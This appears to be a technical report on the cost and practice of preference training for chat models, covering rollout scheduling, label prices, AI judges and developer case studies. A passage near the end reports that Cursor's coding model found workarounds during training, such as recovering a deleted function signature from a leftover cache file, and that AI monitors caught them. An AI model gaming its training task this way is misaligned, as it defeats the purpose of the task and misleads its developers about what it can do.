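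The advantage fades as the short answers finish. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one copy of a generator was still writing 24 answers at 1,453 tokens a second, while a second copy had one long answer left and produced only 103 tokens a second. Moving five answers from the first copy to the second slowed the first only slightly, to 1,415 tokens a second, and raised the second to 765. The combined speed rose by 40%, from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens a second, with no extra hardware.

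Long answers are rare, but most large batches contain some. Wang and colleagues found that the median answer in a public collection of one million chatbot conversations was 378 tokens long, while 5% of answers were longer than 1,373 tokens. Answer lengths can vary more in reasoning tasks. Hu and colleagues report that the longest 1% of answers to maths problems were more than ten times the median length.

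In synchronous training, the update can't begin until the last answer is finished. He, Li and colleagues recorded the activity of 64 GPUs during one step of a maths run, and the first GPU to finish its answers sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Adding more GPUs doesn't solve this problem, because the model still has to generate each answer's tokens one after another.

The simplest remedy for the shop is the usual cap on answer length. With a 300-token cap, no customer-service reply can delay the batch for long. A maths model may need its longest answers, so a cap could cut off the solutions that training is supposed to reinforce.

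SortedRL gives the inference engine more prompts than it can handle at once, stops generation when enough answers are ready, and trains on those first. Unfinished answers either restart with the new weights or continue from where they stopped. This cut the idle share of GPU time from 74% to under 6%. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B also reached the same score with about 41% fewer samples. However, the short answers that finish first tend to belong to easier puzzles, so the order of training changed too.

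Speculative decoding can speed up the generation of long answers. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead, and the policy checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Done correctly, this leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. RhymeRL, the system in *History Rhymes*, takes its guesses from the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt, because 75% to 95% of their tokens could be reused. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast. The method suits training that goes through the same prompts many times, as Lanchantin and colleagues' did with 1,000 chat prompts, but it can save less time on replies of 200 tokens.

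### What asynchronous training gains

Asynchronous systems let the trainer work while the generator is still producing answers. In a simple version, the generator produces batch 11 while the trainer learns from batch 10. If the two jobs take equally long, this can nearly halve the time per step compared with the same two groups of GPUs taking turns. However, the trainer then learns from answers produced by a model one update behind, and longer queues bring the risks of stale rollouts.

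PipelineRL changes the generator's weights in the middle of an answer. After each update, the engine pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the same answer. One answer can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy, starting with the oldest. The engine keeps the cache computed with earlier versions because recomputing it would take time. Piché and colleagues found that the resulting answers stayed closer to the current policy's distribution than answers generated entirely by an old version.

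PipelineRL trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 17,000 maths problems using 128 H100s, with 48 for generation and 80 for training. It reached the same reward in about half the time of a conventional system that made 32 updates from each large batch of answers. The comparison used 32 updates because conventional training diverged at 64, and smaller batches would have left the GPUs underused.

For the comparison, Piché and colleagues imitated an efficient conventional system with PipelineRL's own software instead of running one on all 128 GPUs, and they partly estimated its speed from measurements on fewer machines. The doubling is plausible, but less certain than if they had timed such a system directly.

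*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides separate support. The study used an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems to compare PipelineRL with the more common approach of generating a large batch and making several updates from it. Both reached similar final performance, but PipelineRL needed much less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle. It worked best when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the generator.

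DORA keeps several versions of the policy running at once, so a long answer finishes under the version that began it while newer versions start on other prompts. Hu and colleagues made generation up to 8.2 times as fast as in synchronous training, but the whole process only up to 2.12 times as fast.

These speed-ups are hard to compare across papers. Gholipour and colleagues point to StreamRL, which was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as a widely used library but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline that its own developers built. Only 12 of the 80 methods they reviewed came with evidence of both faster processing and less generation needed for learning. A system can process twice as many answers an hour and still take just as long to reach the same quality if the policy learns less from older answers.

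The shop would probably gain little. Piché and colleagues say that PipelineRL's advantage shrinks when a team has few GPUs, because each GPU has enough answers to generate to stay busy. Short replies of similar length reduce idle time further. With two or four GPUs, the shop should start with synchronous training on shared hardware and measure how long the GPUs sit idle before adding anything more complicated.

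If idle time is a problem, many libraries already offer some overlap between generation and training. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* describes a queue that holds one batch by default, with a separate setting for changing the weights in the middle of an answer. Changing the weights mid-answer without stopping generation is much less common than overlap. In Hugging Face's comparison, only PipelineRL and one other library could do it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, calls PipelineRL the de facto choice in open-source training, which seems too strong for this feature.

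Semi-online DPO is a simpler way to keep the generator busy. With s = 10 and 32 prompts per update, the engine can take 320 prompts at once. Lanchantin and colleagues say the time saved depends on how well the software runs these generations in parallel, and they expect the saving to matter most for large models.

### Serving the finished model

Once training ends, the developer can delete the reference model, reward model, critic and optimiser state. The policy has the same architecture and number of parameters as before, so a GPU does the same calculations for each token, at the same serving cost, whether DPO, GRPO or PPO set the weights. An eight-billion-parameter model still takes 16 GB of memory, plus its cache.

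Answer length is the main exception. At 6,300 tokens a second, one GPU can write about 31 replies of 200 tokens each second, or about 157 replies of 40 tokens, ignoring the time spent reading the questions. Shorter replies also leave room in the cache to serve more customers at once. If preference training cuts the shop's replies from five paragraphs to two sentences, the savings on serving could cover some of the training cost.

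Longer answers, like those from Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, raise serving costs for as long as the product runs. A team that compares offline and online models should therefore record the average number of tokens per reply alongside the win rate. A model that wins slightly more often but writes replies twice as long may not be worth the extra cost.

If the shop trained with LoRA, it also has to decide whether to merge the adapter into the base model. Merging adds the scaled product BA to each original matrix W. The result is the same size as W, so the merged model needs no extra calculations and no special support from the engine. Rounding can change the merged weights slightly, so the shop should repeat its tests on the merged version.

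The disadvantage appears when a company has several products. Suppose the shop wants separate models for customer support, product descriptions and eight other jobs. Ten merged models take 160 GB. One base model with ten adapters of 84 MB each takes less than 17 GB:

| Arrangement | One product | Ten products | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 16 GB | 160 GB | None |
| One base model with separate adapters | 16.1 GB | 16.8 GB | Small matrix multiplications for the adapter |

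Engines such as vLLM can keep several adapters loaded and apply the right one to each request. Each read of the base weights can then serve requests for different products, which helps when no single product has enough traffic to keep a GPU busy. At rank 16, an adapter adds less than 1% to the base model's computation, but it can slow responses by a larger percentage because GPUs handle many small operations inefficiently. The shop should time both arrangements with its own traffic.

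For a single busy assistant, merging is the better default. Separate adapters are better for several assistants that each get little traffic, or when the shop wants to test a DPO adapter and a GRPO adapter on live customers without loading two full models. All the adapters must fit the same base weights, so if the shop later moves to a newer base model, it will have to retrain them all.

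## Prices of preference data and experiments with fixed budgets

Judgements about answers can cost a small team far more than the GPUs that learn from them. Li's GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model used $8.40 of GPU time, while 10,000 new human preference pairs can cost $13,000. Methods differ in what they need and how often they need it:

| Method | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
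| Offline DPO | Labelled pairs | Nothing |
| PPO, GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Labelled pairs for the reward model, and unlabelled prompts | GPU time |
| Repeated human labelling | Labelled pairs | New labelled pairs every round |
| Verifiable rewards | Prompts, and a program that checks the answers | GPU time |

An online run with a reward model can use the same preference pairs as an offline run, so its labels need not cost more. It does need extra prompts, but the furniture shop already has thousands of customer questions in its inbox. A checker written in code replaces labels but takes programming time. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls a label from code free, which is true once somebody has written the check and tested it on awkward cases.

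### Current prices and contracts

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, estimates that a preference from a human costs between $1 and more than $10, and one from a language model less than a cent. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 and $0.06 respectively. Lambert says human labour costs about the same as it did then, while models of a given quality keep getting cheaper.

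*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $1.30 per human sample. This is based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to provoke a model into harmful answers and produced 39,000 to 45,000 samples, which works out to $1.30 to $1.55 each. That task is rather different from choosing between two drafts.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Their annotators judged existing pairs, using guidelines that a language model had written for each one, and some of the annotators were authors who worked unpaid. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes. If the five-minute labels cost $0.70, the annotators earned $8.40 an hour, which is below the legal minimum for many employers. A supervisor who costs the shop $30 an hour and needs a minute per pair would produce labels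 at $0.50 each.

Annotation is also slow. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months.

Vendors usually sell labels in large contracts. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks settling the instructions, so the buyer will probably discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. If a buyer paid $1.30 per pair and discarded 30%, each usable pair would cost $1.86.

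Teams hope that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training code isn't ready by then may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Vendors also favour large or well-known customers, and Lambert describes buyers who got the data they had paid for only after threatening legal action. The shop is better off having its own support staff compare the answers, as they also know the refund policy.

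### Ten thousand pairs, once or five times

Suppose the shop wants 10,000 pairs and plans five rounds of training. The table leaves out prompts, which it already has.

| Source of judgements | First round | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New human pairs every round, at $1.30 | $13,000 | $65,000 |
| New human pairs every round, at $0.50 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Human pairs once, at $1.30, then a reward model | $13,000 | $13,000 plus compute |
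| New AI-labelled pairs every round, at about $0.01 | $102 | $510 |

Compute is cheap when replies are short. Generating eight 200-token replies to each of 10,000 questions takes 16 million tokens per round, or 64 million over the last four rounds. One H100 can generate these in about three hours at 6,300 tokens a second, which costs less than $10 at $3 an hour. Scoring and training cost more than generation, but far less than the $52,000 price of four more rounds of human labels.

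Collecting new human labels also takes time. At the pace of Liu and colleagues, 10,000 labels take three to five weeks, so five rounds of that size would take four to six months.

Asghari and colleagues make the best case for paying for new labels. Their method collects comparisons where the reward model is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. At $1.30 per label, that would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000. They expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels, based on extrapolation. Their annotators were simulated and, unlike real ones, did not get tired or answer inconsistently.

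Some of the saving may come from choosing better pairs rather than newer ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* argues that a dataset collected in advance wastes expensive labels because it can't adapt to where the reward model is still uncertain. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways of choosing pairs when labels are scarce. The best method clearly beat random selection. It combined a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records, with a rule that favours informative pairs. The shop could apply the same idea by not asking its supervisors to compare an excellent draft with an obviously terrible one.

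### When old labels stop fitting

A preference label stays valid for the two replies it compares as long as the shop's rules and tastes don't change. But once the assistant has stopped writing five-paragraph replies, it learns very little from another pair that penalises them, and a reward model trained on such pairs may keep rewarding brevity until replies are too short to help.

Lambert says that preference data should come from the current family of models, because models differ in how they tend to answer. This is looser than the strict definition of on-policy data, so the shop needn't replace its labels after every model update. He also admits that the need for such data is not well documented. The Llama 2 developers collected theirs in 14 stages, but a small team can't infer from that how long a batch will stay useful.

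For about $260, the shop can test its labels by repeating the agreement check it made before training on 200 pairs of the policy's latest replies. If agreement has fallen from 80% to 65%, the drop is more than three times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop could then buy 1,000 new pairs per round instead of 10,000. Four later rounds would cost $5,200 and bring the total to $18,200.

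Some changes make many labels out of date at once. If the refund period changes from 30 days to 14, every chosen reply that gives the period as 30 days becomes a bad example, whichever model wrote it. Moving to a new base model is less drastic but requires the same test.

### One budget, spent on people or on models

Banerjee and colleagues compared preference data bought from people and from language models on the same budget. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two tasks: giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. Every run used LoRA, first for SFT on the chosen answers and then for offline DPO on the preference pairs.

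The human data came from existing datasets, priced as if a team had to commission them. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model played a randomly chosen persona, wrote the conversation and gave two candidate answers. Qwen3-32B then compared the two answers 32 times, in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. This cost $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, at commercial prices per token.

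The experiments trained models on human and synthetic preference data at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and on human data alone at $13,000. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. For 2,048 test prompts, another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Helpfulness then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that additional data from one small generator and one judge adds less and less new information. As Olmo got worse, the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The shop could count unfinished sentences at every checkpoint at almost no cost.

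Human data from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset hardly helped at $1,000 or less. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The experiments included no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so the point at which human data overtook synthetic data for Llama and Qwen could be anywhere in that range.

On summaries, human data never caught up. For Llama, it reached a win rate of 59% at $13,000, against 72% for the best synthetic run. Small amounts of human data even made Qwen worse:

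| Human pairs | Cost at $1.30 each | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

This is probably because Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and training on a few hundred examples weakened that skill without teaching it a better one. A business that starts from a good chat model and has its supervisors label 200 pairs could have the same problem, so it should compare the tuned model with the original before releasing it.

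The result depends on the price of human labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but real prices vary much more widely. At $0.50 per pair, 10,000 pairs cost $5,000, which is still far more than the synthetic data needed. At $0.10, the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they cost $1,000, and human data would give better helpfulness than synthetic data for two of the three models at the largest shared budget.

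A language model also did all the grading, and its preferences could resemble those of the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. To check the grader, two of the authors each judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the grader 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with the grader more often than with each other. These results are reassuring, although 50 comparisons is a small sample.

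For the shop, the bigger limitation is probably that the experiment started from base models, two of which could barely summarise before training. Part of the improvement from the cheap data was the basic ability to answer a request, which a finished chat model already has. All the training was also offline, so the experiment can't show whether 10,000 human pairs would be worth more as training data for a reward model that then scores new answers.

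### How far to trust an AI judge's labels

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisier but less biased than AI preferences. More labels can average out noise but not bias. For example, if three labellers each pick the better reply 76% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 85% of the time.

Asking one AI judge many times doesn't help nearly as much. In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, 92% of Qwen3-32B's votes on helpfulness matched its own majority. If such a judge is biased towards long replies, the bias will affect nearly all 32 votes. Those votes cost $1,053 of the helpfulness dataset's $1,068 total, or about $0.0003 each. The shop could start with four or five votes per pair and spend the savings on a second judge from a different developer. Lambert notes that models tend to favour their own answers, which is another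 reason to use a judge from a different family than the policy.

Liu and colleagues measured how often several ways of labelling agreed with their most carefully checked human labels:

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

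Guessing would give 50%, so 63% on subjective pairs is poor. For the shop, a wrong refund deadline is objective and a cold tone is subjective. The people who provided the checked labels used AI tools themselves, which gives the combined methods an advantage in this test. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones should do better, at least on facts.

The last row suggests a cheap improvement. Liu and colleagues put up to eight human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt, chosen for their similarity to the pair being judged. Eight examples totalling 4,000 tokens would add about a tenth of a cent per vote at the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*. Used this way, a few hundred labels from the shop's supervisors could guide the labelling of many thousands of pairs.

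In their experiments, reward models trained on better labels scored higher. Filtering public preference data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Human annotators helped more when they had more resources. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2.

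The benefit carried over to online training. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with an older reward model of the same size lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new reward model raised it to 40.9. A team that pays for online training but saves money on the reward model's labels could end up with a worse model than it started with.

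Different starting points may explain why these findings seem to clash with the success of cheap synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues taught base models to answer requests, and a rough judge is good enough for that. Liu and colleagues were improving an already good reward model, whose remaining errors were ones that AI judges also tend to make. The early plateau of synthetic data fits this account.

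### Splitting the work between people and models

Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting a budget between human and synthetic data did worse in nearly every case than using the better source alone. Human helpfulness data costs about 130 times as much per pair as synthetic data, so even spending 90% of a budget on human data leaves enough to buy about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. They therefore tested splits that put 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget into human data. With these mixtures, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

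Those mixtures did not account for which pairs most needed human judgement. HyPER, a method that Miranda and colleagues published in 2025, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different splits of the labelling between people and AI, and uses the prediction to decide which comparisons people should judge. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER's experiments covered reward models and picking the best of several answers, and left open whether the benefit carries over to DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method sends selected comparisons to people, keeps the AI judge's probabilities for the others, and trains with DPO on both.

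The shop could do something similar by hand. It could have an AI judge label all 10,000 pairs for $102, then pay supervisors $1.30 per pair to relabel the 1,000 with the most evenly split votes, for a total of about $1,400. Supervisors should also check a random sample of the pairs with unanimous votes, because a biased judge can make the same mistake in every vote.

Teams with more money can look at the $50,000 example in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but its costs exceed that budget. The example allocates $25,000 to 50,000 human labels and $25,000 to 500,000 guided AI labels, then adds several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. A budget of $50,000 would cover 50,000 human labels at $0.50, 300,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 and a million filtered pairs at $0.01. That much data is meant for a general-purpose reward model, and a furniture shop's assistant needs far less.

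### Feedback from customers and staff

Once the assistant is live, the shop can collect judgements from its users. Besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that suit KTO, Lambert describes a design in which the user chooses between two replies. Some companies train on the results, and others use them only to compare models.

Thumbs ratings cost almost nothing, but the customers who give them aren't typical. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 chats go well. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 8% of the dissatisfied ones press a button, the shop gets 80 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, so two-thirds of the ratings are negative although 80% of the chats went well. Reweighting the two labels corrects their proportions, but the negative ratings will still come mostly from customers whose sofas are late, and the model may learn to avoid good replies about late deliveries.

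Asking customers to choose between two replies avoids that problem, because the sofa is equally late whichever they choose. But customers can't tell whether a reply is correct. If one reply promises a refund within 30 days and the other promises 60, many will choose the second. The shop should run its deadline check first and show customers only replies that pass.

Votes on public sites have similar faults. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 100,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. It predicted other votes from the site with 69.4% accuracy, better than models trained on any of the other public datasets they tried. But it scored only 58.4% on a test of whether reward models rate responses on substance rather than style, while the version trained on HelpSteer3 scored 70.4%.

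Training on Reddit votes gave even worse results. Banerjee and colleagues used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which treats a comment as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. All three models performed worse than their untrained baselines. Filtering the data by topic and by the size of the preferred comment's lead didn't fix this, probably because people also vote for jokes and for the comments they see first.

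Edits by support staff may be the shop's best source of preference pairs. When an employee corrects the assistant's draft before sending it, the corrected reply is the chosen answer and the draft is the rejected one, and the employee would have made the correction anyway. But pairs that differ by only a word or two can cause likelihood displacement in DPO, so the shop should use the larger rewrites for DPO and the small factual corrections to improve its checker.

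Paid labels also have a selection problem. Lambert lists as an open question whether the preferences people express at work match those of the eventual users. The shop could compare its supervisors' choices with its customers' on a few hundred pairs before relying on either group.

### Free datasets

The human data priced at $13,000 in the fixed-budget experiment comes from HelpSteer3, which is free and has a CC BY 4.0 licence that allows commercial use with attribution. Banerjee and colleagues count about 18,000 general pairs in it, which would cost $23,400 to commission at the price they used. HelpSteer3 probably did so much better than the Reddit data because its annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines.

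The Stanford dataset has no formal licence. The synthetic datasets in *Human or Synthetic?* will be for non-commercial research only, because their personas come from a collection with that restriction. The shop can avoid these licensing problems by generating preference pairs from its own customers' questions, after removing names and addresses.

Adding more free preference data does not always improve a reward model. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on the best dataset averaged 69.4 across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.9 for all the datasets together and 68.2 for HelpSteer3. In another experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a good starting set brought almost no improvement.

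Public pairs also come from other models and contain nothing about the shop's refund deadline, so they are better suited to training a general reward model than to DPO on the shop's own assistant. The shop may not even need to train a reward model, since the Skywork reward models are free to download. It would then need to pay only for the few hundred judgements used to test whether such a model agrees with its supervisors.

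## Reports from model developers and product companies on recipes, staff and software

Engineering time has no published price, and controlled experiments seldom record it, so the best evidence comes from developers' own accounts of how they built their models. Many of these developers run DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards, or skip DPO and put their effort into the online stage.

### Recipes of open-weight models

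In 2022, the standard recipe for a chat model had three steps: SFT, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and PPO. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers added more stages in 2024, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale online training the centre of the recipe.

The table shows what several developers did besides SFT:

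| Model | Developer | Offline preference stage | Online stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI | DPO | PPO with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | None | GRPO, in two stages |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | A DPO variant | None |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | DPO | A GRPO variant, mostly with verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | None | GRPO with verifiable rewards, then with a reward model |

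In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, offline training with DPO improves general qualities such as helpfulness, and a later online stage concentrates on maths, code and instructions that a program can check. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, has no online stage after its offline training. Its developers averaged the resulting weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, partly to recover the model's ability to handle long documents.

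DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by running GRPO on a base model without SFT. It used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour in R1, which then went through SFT, online training, more SFT on the best sampled answers, and a final online stage.

These recipes are poor evidence about whether offline or online preference optimisation works better. A developer who adds an online stage after DPO also adds prompts, compute and weeks of work, and any of these could explain the improvement.

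### Specialist models and on-policy distillation

In 2026, some developers began training several specialist models and using them to teach a single student model. The developer starts with a shared SFT model and trains a copy of it for each subject with the older methods; these copies are the specialists. Lambert traces this approach to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models whose developers adopted it.

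The last stage, on-policy distillation, works like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The specialist for that subject reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one.

The signal for each token is

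log( π_specialist(token) / π_student(token) )

and it takes the place of the advantage in PPO or GRPO. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant writes that customers have "60" days to return a sofa. If the student gave "60" a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.61. If the student had written "30", with a probability of 0.4 against the specialist's 0.8, the signal would have been +0.69.

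These updates, averaged over the student's answers, reduce the KL divergence between the student and the specialist. The objective is therefore the usual KL penalty, with the specialist in place of the reference model and no reward term.

No person or reward model has to compare answers at this stage. Every token gets its own signal, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage. The developer still needs a generation engine, and needs labels or checks earlier to train each specialist. Ordinary distillation, which is SFT on text the specialist wrote, doesn't need the generation engine, but it also doesn't correct the mistakes that arise in the student's own text.

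A team can also do this without a specialist. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes a version of this method for a coding model that sometimes calls tools that don't exist. One such error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools just before the error and recomputes the model's probabilities. The model with the reminder then acts as the teacher for the same model without it, for that turn only.

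The shop could instruct the teacher copy to answer in two sentences, then train the assistant to do the same without the instruction. This would suit brevity better than refund deadlines, which can change and are easier to update in the prompt. The method can only teach what the model already does when given such an instruction.

### Thomson Reuters and the cost of each stage

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal, tax and news information, released a model called Thomson in August 2026. In the company's technical report, *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how they adapted Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. They first adjusted its values with a small edit to the weights and a round of DPO. They then continued its pre-training on 200 billion tokens, averaged the new weights with the earlier ones to restore lost abilities, and finished with two stages of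 DPO and two of online reinforcement learning.

Continued pre-training teaches a model knowledge by having it predict the next token of ordinary documents. It isn't preference training, so its cost shouldn't count towards either method. Chen and colleagues list the GPU time for each stage, so the costs can be separated. The dollar figures below spread the reported maximum of $450,000 evenly over all the GPU-hours, at about $5.12 per GPU-hour.

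| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of total | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 | 41.4% | $186,000 |
| DPO, both stages | 1,000 | 1.1% | $5,000 |
| Online training, both stages | 50,500 | 57.5% | $259,000 |

The two DPO stages took under 16 hours, and the two online stages took more than eight days. The language models that judged answers during online training alone used about 6,400 GPU-hours, over six times as many as all the DPO training. But the stages had different purposes, so these figures don't measure how much time or compute each method would need to reach the same quality. The DPO figure also excludes the compute used by the large models that wrote and judged the preference pairs.

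The final run accounted for about 1% of the whole project's cost. LawNext (2026) reports that the company invested about $40 million in staff and compute over two years. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, puts the core team at roughly 30 scientists and engineers, based on an interview with the company's chief technology officer. Chen and colleagues say that most of the money went into reusable research, infrastructure and experiments. Once these existed, the team took three months to go from its first experiments with Qwen3.5 to a finished model.

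The team had also practised on other models. It grew out of Safe Sign, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in August 2024. The company says it has changed the base model many times since then (Thomson Reuters, 2026). According to Lorica, the company first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the model better at the target tasks but worse at others.

Chen and colleagues argue that a wide range of institutions could follow their example. Lambert, however, says that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. The Thomson figures support Lambert's view more than the technical report suggests, because few institutions can spend $40 million or, as Lorica notes, call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts.

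### Why Thomson Reuters used DPO before online training

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for starting with DPO. Online training is expensive, and some behaviour, such as knowing the model's own name or following a fixed output format, is easier to specify with examples than to find by trial and error.

They skipped a separate SFT stage because it quickly damaged the model's general abilities, even with varied data. Instead, they added an SFT term to the DPO loss and chose its weight for each dataset. The weight was large where the data contained strictly correct answers or formats, and small or zero where preferences concerned style. The shop could use a high weight for replies about refund rules and a low one for replies to angry customers.

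Some of their preference pairs didn't need a judge. When they gave Qwen3.5 a research question and a set of search tools, it answered without searching 81% of the time, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven invented web addresses. They therefore built pairs in which the rejected answer used no tool and the chosen one began with a search, a difference that a short program can check.

To check that DPO had prepared the model for online training, they sampled up to eight answers to each unseen prompt and recorded the best reward. DPO raised the best reward for every number of samples, on all four groups of tasks, so the average answer had improved and the policy had kept the variety that online training needs. But they compared the policy before and after DPO rather than two finished online runs, so the test didn't measure how much DPO improved the final model.

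The second online stage trained the model to research legal questions from start to finish. Language models scored its reports higher on factuality (from 0.62 to 0.80) and completeness (from 0.71 to 0.79), but slightly lower on conciseness (from 0.48 to 0.45). The shop wants short replies, so it would have to reward brevity explicitly.

The finished model averaged 78.5 across all the company's benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for Qwen3.5, although its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Thomson now handles 5% to 10% of the model requests in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, according to Lorica. Models from other companies handle most of the rest.

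### Cursor's online system

Cursor put its preference and reward work into online training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The main text describes the system in detail but gives neither a cost nor a head count, so a smaller team can't use it to set a budget.

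Cursor used a training algorithm close to Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and trained on each prompt only once.

The surrounding software is much more elaborate than the algorithm. In a coding rollout, the model reads files, runs programs and edits code, so each rollout gets its own virtual machine. Cursor can start more than 500 of these machines a second in each cluster. It also runs a copy of its production servers so that the tools behave as they do for customers. Fireworks AI, a company that serves models, generates the answers. After every update, Cursor sends Fireworks only the changes to the weights, which come to a few gigabytes.

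The shop wouldn't need virtual machines to train an assistant that only writes replies. But if the assistant can look up orders or issue refunds, the shop would need a test copy of its order system so that training doesn't refund real customers. Tasks with tools also take much longer. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft in which a typical instruction-following rollout took 2 minutes and one turn, while a software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

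On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. The tasks come from Cursor's engineers, which makes them realistic but favours a model trained for the same product. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public coding test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it and 73.0 when its own developers did, so the improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi K2.5 score is used.

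Cursor also had to keep adding rewards. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes used only the terminal. With Composer 2.5, the problems became harder to spot. When asked to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from codebases, the model recovered one deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor used AI agents as monitors to find such workarounds.

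Cursor said in *Cursor partners with SpaceX on model training* that a lack of compute was holding back its training. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026.

### Training on live users

Cursor also trains on how customers respond to its models. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

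0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size.

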